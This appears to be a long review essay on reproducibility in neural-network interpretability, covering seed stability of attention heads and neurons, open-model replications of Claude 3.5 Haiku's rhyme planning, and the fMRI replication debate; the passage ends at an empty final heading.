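A head gets a stability score of 1 if every other network has a head in the same layer with an identical attention pattern. In a design with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in deeper designs, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew as networks got deeper. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly.

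A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token behave identically at the first token, where both can only attend to that token itself.

| Token | Previous-token head attends to | First-token head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | The |
| cat | The | The |
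| sat | cat | The |

Bali and colleagues found that the stability of attention heads drops sharply as prompts get longer, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop probably comes from how similarity is measured. Two heads that do different things but agree on two of three tokens have a similarity of 0.67. If they still agreed on only two tokens in a 50-token prompt, their similarity would fall to 0.04.

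Matching each head to its best counterpart also favours layers whose heads resemble one another. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the first token, each will have an excellent match in any other network with one such head. The team found that heads are most distinct from one another in middle layers and more alike in early and late ones. Heads in middle layers do match less well by this measure, but this could partly reflect how specialised they are.

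The paper also reports that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. The team removed each head in turn from one network by zero ablation, measured how much worse the network predicted text, and correlated the damage with stability within each layer. The correlations tended to be negative, especially in later layers, meaning that removing less stable heads did more damage. This is the weakest of the main findings. The paper calls the correlations small and somewhat noisy, each is based on only 8 to 16 heads, and zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance.

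### Weight decay and the residual stream

The evidence on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, is stronger. Bali and colleagues trained each design with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the other updates. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in all attention-only designs. The gains were small in shallow networks with MLP layers. Because AdamW barely changed prediction quality, developers could use it to make heads more reproducible.

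The suggested reason is that large weights make heads less stable. Query weights help determine where a head attends. In both versions of GPT-2 small, layers with larger query weights had less stable heads (correlations of −0.51 and −0.82). Across the 8-layer designs, the correlation ranged from −0.84 to −0.03, so weight size doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. The paper's correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer networks are uninformative because any two points lie on a line.

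The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), but used cosine scores for the heads. CKA measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between the two networks. CKA and cosine scores are on different scales, so the size of the difference means little.

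CKA also ignores rotations. Suppose one network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). CKA treats these arrangements as identical because a quarter turn converts the first into the second. A probe that detects cats from the first number would work in the first network and fail in the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine Pythia-70M seeds and found that their residual streams differed by what looked statistically like a random rotation. Retrained networks may therefore arrange information in much the same way, but a direction found in one can't simply be reused in another.

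### Similar timing, different places

Trott studied position and development in heads that attend to the previous token. He tested nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M, on English stories at 16 points in training. For every head, he calculated the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and attended to the previous token more strongly.

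These correlations make the timing look more exact than it is. Any two curves that start low and rise steeply at about the same time will be highly correlated. The early checkpoints also roughly double in step number, from 256 to 512 to 1,000, so Trott could not have detected a difference of 100 steps. Still, the rise came at about the same stage of training each time, when it could have come at very different ones.

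The position of these heads varied more across runs. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Averaging over seeds would give a position between the two layers, which describes neither group. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who average over seeds are deciding, often without saying so, that the differences between runs are noise.

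Even models that start from mostly the same weights can develop the same type of head in different positions. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model three times from the same random weights, except for the layers that convert tokens to and from activations. The runs also differed in data order and in how they split text into tokens. They looked for previous-token heads and for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. Twelve heads became induction heads, each in only one run. The previous-token heads overlapped slightly between pairs of runs, with a Jaccard index of 0.14.

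The sets of induction heads overlapped much more when the shared weights came from a model already trained on English. After further training with three seeds, the sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.83, and the heads common to all three runs were exactly the original model's induction heads. The positions of these heads seem to depend more on a network's history than on its design. A finding about particular heads might therefore apply to later versions of the same model, even if it wouldn't apply to a model retrained from scratch.

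*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) suggests why the positions vary. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a network with three layers of one head each has three possible pairs. The possible circuits compete or cooperate during training, and the paper found it hard to predict from the starting weights which one would form. GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has thousands of possible pairs.

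Some networks use different layers for the same task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes six runs of a small eight-layer model that had to repeat a secret code mentioned earlier in a text. In run 42, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer did not reduce accuracy. In run 271, a search found four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

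Removing the four first-layer heads in run 271 that have the same numbers as run 42's also cut accuracy, to 25%. The paper concludes that both runs use those four heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this would be a strange coincidence. The randomly chosen control heads for run 271 came from its last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage.

### One head or five

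Attention patterns can't show whether a head affects the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, therefore used activation patching on ten runs of Pythia-160M, with the same kind of task as the Mary sentence. They paired prompts with different repeated names and copied selected heads' outputs at the last token from the first prompt to the second. The patch succeeded if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if patching it succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

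| Smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (the smallest found) | 1 |

All ten runs solved the task with 91% to 99% accuracy, so these differences could not be detected from accuracy. The team tested each head individually and, where needed, every pair, so no smaller set exists for the first three rows. For the last row, a set of three or four heads might exist.

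A cut-off can exaggerate small differences, since a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% doesn't. But it can't explain all the variation between runs, because the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another.

Results don't always vary this much between seeds. He and colleagues also tested five retrained versions of GPT-2 small, and in each one exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. The five versions share a training recipe that differs from the original's, so the recipe may matter more here than the seed.

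The number of heads needed also changed within a single run. In the run the team followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore differ as much as two seeds. This limits what Trott's result implies, because heads can appear at the expected point in training and other heads can later take over their function.

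### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for neurons in an earlier paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared neuron activity on 100 million tokens of text across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

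With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best correlation − average best correlation after mixing

If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the mixed versions average 0.2, its excess is 0.6. The team called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons had clear roles, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet or to a comma in the previous token.

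These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small runs through training and found that 5.7% of neurons were universal at the last checkpoint studied. With a cut-off of 0.4 the figure was 11.3%, and with 0.6 it was 2.4%. Most universal neurons stayed universal as training continued, though less reliably in layers 3 to 5, roughly where Bali and colleagues found the least stable heads.

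Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 small hardly uses about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe without a separate check.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. That doesn't quite follow, because two networks could divide the same work differently among neurons that are all easy to interpret, and few of them would have a close match in the other network.

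### Controls that depend on a random draw

Comparisons like these often rely on removing random heads as a control. In the Pythia 1B example from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the task was to continue a repeated sequence. Removing the 11 heads that appeared to continue the sequence cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0%. Accuracy was 36.05% after removing the original random set of heads, but it averaged 8.02% across eight other random sets and was only 0.65% for one of them.

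A researcher who saw only the original draw would think the 11 chosen heads were very different from random ones, while someone who saw only the 0.65% draw would think random heads mattered almost as much. Rerunning the code with its original seed wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would select the same random heads again.

The paper reports two tests for a cause. The first removed only the most suspicious heads in the original draw, and the second kept those heads and removed the rest. Neither test identified a consistent mechanism. The spread was smaller in OLMoE, a larger open model, where eight draws averaged 6.73% and ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%.

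### Models that exist in only one copy

Most large models have no second version, trained from a different seed, for researchers to examine. The *PolyPythias* collection stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost of training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained from different seeds, but those models were not public. Requiring researchers to test several seeds could therefore push them towards small models and away from the ones people use.

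Trott accepts that the problem is serious, and adds that even the available models aren't a representative sample, since companies and labs build them for their own purposes. He replies that being hard to answer doesn't make a question less important, and that researchers can start with open collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Not every study needs every kind of data. Comparing the positions of heads, for example, requires several finished models but no training checkpoints.

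He also considers that automated tools may soon analyse each new model from scratch, so that nobody needs to generalise from one model to another. He thinks researchers would still need a way to describe what the resulting circuits have in common. For someone who only wants to monitor one deployed model, though, a sound finding about that model may be enough, whether or not it would hold after retraining.

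It is also unclear how far results from small models apply to large ones. Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers diverge more as networks get deeper, which suggests that large models could be less reproducible. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads is more closely aligned among larger models, which suggests the opposite. Bali and colleagues' deepest networks had only 12 layers, and Trott's largest had 410 million parameters.

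## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Outsiders can't examine Haiku's internals because Anthropic keeps its weights private, but other teams have since looked for the same behaviour in open models and found parts of it.

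### Rhymes at the line break

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it. The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line-break token, before Haiku had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise.

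These features came from a *transcoder*, which has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features describe what the layer computes. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), the features read from one layer also help to predict the outputs of all later layers. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

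ŷ₃ = W₁₃z₁ + W₂₃z₂ + W₃₃z₃ + b₃,

where z₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, W₁₃ converts them into a contribution to layer 3's output, and b₃ is a constant. Haiku's CLT has 30 million features.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's MLP layers with the CLT, following a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They kept the attention patterns from the original run and added "error nodes" for whatever the CLT did not reconstruct. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they could calculate each contribution exactly. If a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of the "rabbit" feature, the connection between them has a weight of 2.

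An *attribution graph* shows the features as nodes and the contributions as edges, with the unimportant ones removed. In the graph for this couplet, features for the sound of "it" contributed to the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. Those features then contributed to others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates Haiku. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attends to a particular token, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that a graph can miss important mechanisms when much of its flow comes from error nodes.

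### Suppressing one word and injecting another

The team tested the graph on Haiku itself by changing features at the line break and letting the model continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, which is important evidence of planning. If Haiku chose the rhyme only at the end of the line, a different rhyme should not affect the earlier words.

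The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, the figure probably counts the two words separately, which would make it 35 out of 50. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which is close in meaning to the injected word.

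Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The CLT may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are success cases. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how often Haiku plans on its own.

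### What outsiders can check

Rerunning the experiment would require both Haiku's weights and its CLT, and Anthropic has released neither. The published description also omits details needed to reimplement it. *Planning or Improvisation?*, a September 2026 replication attempt by Éric Jacopin, notes that the original paper gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities for this experiment, and that its figures are interactive rather than numerical.

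The missing baselines probably matter little for the 70% result, since few of these poems would end in "green" by chance. The missing strengths matter more, because the best strength in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme. In one case, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold. Even then the probability was only 0.009, so a ratio without a baseline can make a weak effect look dramatic.

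Outsiders can still apply the method to other models with the open-source *circuit-tracer* library, which computes attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Two of its four authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, also worked on the Haiku study. But outsiders can only use the library to test whether other models also plan rhymes, and a negative result wouldn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku.

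### Attribution graphs for Qwen3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer instead of a CLT. They say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a word both causes it to produce that word later (*forward planning*) and shapes the words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

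Their clearest evidence comes from very short plans. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, but smaller ones also had features for the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to use "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Multiplying random features did not help.

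The results for couplets were weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning the rhyme when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, it attended back to the first line and retrieved the sound to match.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, multiplying the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the rhyme.

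To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both sets, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme more likely. The researchers did find local planning in a few couplets. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

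*Planning or Improvisation?* cites Hanna and Ameisen's study as having reproduced rhyme planning, but the study reproduced only forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen write that "even large models seldom plan far ahead", and they base their argument that planning emerges with scale mainly on the simpler tasks.

### The last word or the line break

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words and calculated a steering vector for each change of rhyme:

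v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

They added the steering vector v to a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In every model, steering the last word could change the rhyme. Without steering, one Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters ended a line with "where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

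This result doesn't establish planning, because a model that improvises could produce it by looking back at the altered last word when it reached the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what was left. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, at similar rates for steered and ordinary lines. The researchers conclude that planning is universal in these models, even at 1 billion parameters.

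The two teams reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about backward planning in Qwen3 models, possibly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and these could supply the rhyme whatever the rest of the second line said. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect a much smaller contribution from the wording. Beating chance is also a much lower standard than showing that a model usually builds its line around a rhyme.

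Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) then tested the line break in 14 models using activation patching. They wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one token from one run into the other, at every layer. The table shows how often, in five of the models, the second line then rhymed with the first line that the activations came from.

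| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other nine models, patching the line break also worked at most 7% of the time. These percentages are uncertain because each comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for that to matter much.

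Probes could read rhyme information at the line break in the largest model of each family. The large Qwen and Llama models therefore had this information but made almost no use of it. Similarly, Merin's model stored a country's name at a token where replacing it changed nothing. In Gemma 3 27B, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break took over around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

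### Jacopin's tests on small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported replicating the Haiku result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July withdrew part of that claim. The token that the paper had called the planning site was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. The code had also read activations after an MLP layer instead of before it, which made some rhyme features look active at that token. With the error fixed, three features that had seemed active in Gemma were at exactly zero. The error did not affect the steering results.

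*Planning or Improvisation?*, which began as a submission to BlackboxNLP's reproducibility track, splits the original finding into three claims. It tests them on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open CLTs.

| Claim about Haiku | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Supported, but the position is next to the rhyming word |
| That position is the line break | Steering there did not change the rhyme |
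| Features for the planned word are active there | Rhyme features were no more than slightly commoner there than mid-line |

For the first claim, Jacopin examined 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected feature. The effect was detectable in 247 of them, and in each of those it was strongest at the final token. Random features also tended to have their strongest effect there, because steering at the final token acts directly on the choice of the next word. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems. The real features had much larger effects than the random ones, raising the probability of the injected word to 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. In the tests on Qwen3, that probability never reached 1%.

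These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore had them write the whole last line and steered at the line break before it. When the injected word was "around", Gemma put it first in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about", and finished the lines with its usual range of rhymes. Haiku had instead written lines that led up to the injected word.

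Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, "around", the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0. The total across all 720 lines rose from 21 to 38, which looks like weak evidence of planning, but that total includes lines that simply repeated "around".

The last test used activation patching, which doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, then copied the line break's activations from one to the other at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The fourth line rhymed with the other poem's third line in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gemma normally matched the third line's rhyme in 357 of 1,260 lines, so if the line break's activations alone determined the rhyme, hundreds of lines should have switched. Llama rhymed too rarely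 for this test, so the result covers only Gemma.

### Why the results might differ

Small models may not plan their rhymes. Jacopin favours a cautious version of this explanation, calling the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", and estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models tested. Hanna and Ameisen's results also suggest that planning improves with size. But size can't fully explain which models use the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B barely uses it and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's design or its training is responsible.

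Anthropic found its features by working backwards from the word "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it, while Jacopin searched for features whose output directions pointed towards rhyming words. Jacopin's method favours features that make a model say a word immediately, which may be the wrong ones to steer at the line break. The patching result makes the choice of features a poor explanation for Gemma 2 2B, because patching copies everything at the line-break token, not just selected features. Hanna and Ameisen worked backwards from the rhyming word, as Anthropic did, and also found little long-range planning in Qwen3.

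The original result might also be specific to Haiku, or to the poems that Anthropic chose to present. Results from Gemma 3 27B, which another company trained, are good evidence against the first possibility. Two teams using different methods found that the model's activations at the line break help control the rhyme, and steering them also changes the words before the rhyme.

However, most of the evidence from Gemma 3 27B concerns groups of rhyming words, while Haiku's features represented particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" or "light" specifically, they could change the word's probability by at most 50% in Gemma 3 27B and 20% in Gemma 2 9B. An attribution graph for Gemma 3 27B could show whether the model has features for single planned words at the line break. Only Anthropic can show how often Haiku plans, by tracing a random sample of its poems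 and publishing every result.

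## The replication debate in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers also try to work out what each part of a complex network does, and they began debating reproducibility well before interpretability researchers did. Their main tool is functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the scanned space into small blocks called *voxels*, about 130,000 in a typical scan. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task with its signal at rest, then report the places where the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

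### Ten thousand tests of pure noise

To decide what is too large, researchers calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the task had no effect. If they accept anything below 0.05, a test on pure noise gives a false positive 5% of the time. That is tolerable for one test, but 10,000 independent tests of pure noise give, on average,

10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false positives.

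The chance of getting none at all is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons* problem.

Researchers can correct for this by controlling the *familywise error rate*, the probability of even one false positive anywhere. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 10,000 voxels would need a p-value below 0.000005. A more lenient option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. If a study controls this rate at 5% and reports 200 active voxels, researchers should expect up to 10 of them to be false.

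Early fMRI studies often did neither and used a threshold of 0.001. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that 100,000 tests at that threshold could still produce about 100 false positives.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. With an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, 16 of the 8,064 voxels appeared active, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to clump together and look like real activity. Both kinds of correction removed all 16, even when the team relaxed the error rate to 25%.

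Most researchers already knew about the problem. In their longer paper (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues surveyed 490 fMRI studies that five journals had published in 2008, and found that 347 (71%) had used a correction. Of 42 studies at one conference poster session, only 9 had. The salmon study is therefore good evidence against the large minority of uncorrected results, but not against fMRI in general.

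### False positives after correction

A correction works only if the software correctly calculates what chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested this in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), using scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They gave the software an invented task schedule, drew two groups of people at random, and looked for differences between the groups. Any difference they found was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reports 3 million such analyses in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common fMRI packages.

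With the familywise error rate set to 5%, about 50 in every 1,000 analyses should have produced a false positive. Tests of individual voxels did so no more often than that, and often less. The excess false positives came from *cluster inference*, which keeps every voxel that passes a lenient threshold, then tests whether any clump of them is too big to be due to chance. When the first threshold was 0.01, up to 60% of analyses found a false cluster.

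The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clumps arise by chance more often than the packages calculated. Setting the first threshold at 0.001 produced smaller clumps and much lower error rates. An alternative, the permutation test, doesn't assume any curve and instead shuffles the group labels many times and records how big the clumps get. Its error rate was the correct 5% when comparing two groups, though not always when testing a single group.

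The 2016 paper also said that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which led to headlines suggesting that all of fMRI was suspect. Discover's article on *Cluster Failure* explains that 40,000 was roughly the number of all existing fMRI studies. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) changed the phrase to "a number of fMRI studies" and said that the main impact might be on weakly significant results. *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used the 0.01 threshold. Even for those 2,300 or so studies, the 60% is the error rate when there is no effect to find, so it doesn't mean that 60% of their findings are false.

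Critics replied that the invented tasks were unrealistic and that everyone had the same task schedule, so the "false" positives might reflect something real that people's brains did at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues added more realistic schedules, including one that differed for each person, and the error rates did not fall. But they found that resting scans contain shared artefacts, probably from breathing and heartbeat, which had affected the single-group tests. After they cleaned the data and tested for changes in both directions, the permutation test gave the correct error rate on every dataset. The standard FSL method they tried on the cleaned data still gave too many false positives. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the original paper had not discussed.

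### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even with sound statistics, researchers face many choices, such as how much to smooth the images, how to model head movement, and where to draw a region's borders. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much these choices matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions about gains and losses. The teams had up to 100 days to use their normal methods to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in one brain region. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

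| Number of hypotheses | Teams reporting a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% |
| 5 | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| 3 | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis; the maximum possible is 50%. Researchers in the field had expected more positive results. In betting markets, team members predicted that an average of 60% of teams would report a positive result for each hypothesis, and outsiders predicted 69%. The actual average was under a third.

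The teams' underlying results agreed better than their conclusions did. Each team produced a map with a score for every voxel, then applied a threshold to decide which voxels were active. A voxel near the threshold can be active in one map and inactive in another even if its two scores are almost the same, just like a circuit connection near its cut-off. Among voxels that any team called active, the typical overlap between two teams ranged from 0.00 to 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. For the maps without thresholds, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar teams. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on how to display brain images, criticizes people for citing the study almost entirely for the disagreement.

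However, thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement, because the conclusions varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one set of region borders to all the maps. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of these teams had made the mistake of not separating the brain's response to gains from its general response to the task.

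Pooling the teams' maps supported four of the nine hypotheses, while only one had majority support among the teams. Their disagreement should worry anyone reading a single fMRI paper, but the data contained more reliable information than the teams' yes-or-no answers suggested.

### Small samples and weak links

The studies above mostly examined which brain regions respond to a task. Other studies test whether people who differ in cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms also have different brains, and sample size matters far more for these. *Power failure* (Button et al., 2013) argued that small samples make neuroscience unreliable. *Power* is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Studies with low power miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 25 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true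 correlation is 0.10, it will be significant only when chance makes it look at least about four times as strong.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how strongly brain measures correlate with traits, using three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. In the main analysis, which used strictly cleaned scans of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. The median brain-imaging study has about 25 people, and at that size chance can shift a correlation by about 0.52 in either direction, so two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same link.

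In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of these links were significant in both the original sample and a second sample of the same size. With 1,964 people in each sample, only 25% were. Correcting for multiple comparisons made replication harder, because a weak link is less likely to pass a stricter threshold twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting one of the strongest 1% of links, a study needs about 2,200 people without correction and 9,500 with it. Correction is still necessary to prevent false positives like those in the salmon's brain, but it can't make up for a small sample.

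These numbers don't apply to all brain imaging. Marek and colleagues say that studies of brain injuries, treatments and changes within one person have larger effects and need fewer people. When researchers compare scans of the same person during two tasks, the stable differences between people cancel out. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain regions can replicate with fewer people than tests of one region at a time. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) reported that study design can also increase replicability. Such research therefore doesn't always need thousands of people, but 25 is clearly too few to study a link between one brain measure and one trait.

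### What changed, and what had not by 2026

By 2018, all three major software packages supported permutation tests. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended sharing data, code and unthresholded maps, registering analysis plans in advance, and analysing complex datasets in several ways. They acknowledged that registering plans would not have stopped the 70 teams in their study from choosing different ones.

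Researchers have since built tools for comparing analyses. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (2025) is a public dataset for studying how the choice of method changes fMRI results. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) combines results from different analyses of the same data, using maps from 55 of the 70 teams as an example. It assumes that every analysis is correct, which is risky because several of the original teams had specified their models wrongly. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) extended the many-team approach to a technique that measures brain activity with infrared light, giving many teams the same recordings.

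In *Executable Science*, Kressin Palacios, Li and Armeni (2025) describe how shared code helped them test a published model that predicts a person's brain activity from the words of a story. With the original code and a few changed settings, the predictions correlated with the real activity at about 0.09, as in the original paper. With their own code, written from the published description, the best correlation was 0.05. They traced the gap to a step in the original regression code that removed minor patterns from the word data. Without the original code, they might have concluded that the finding was exaggerated.

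The argument about small samples continued in 2026. In April, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reported failing to reproduce a link between personality and brain connections, though it did not conclude that no link exists. In July, Mackenzie (2026) reported in *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* that findings from several foundational imaging studies had not held up in later research.

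### Dead salmon in neural networks

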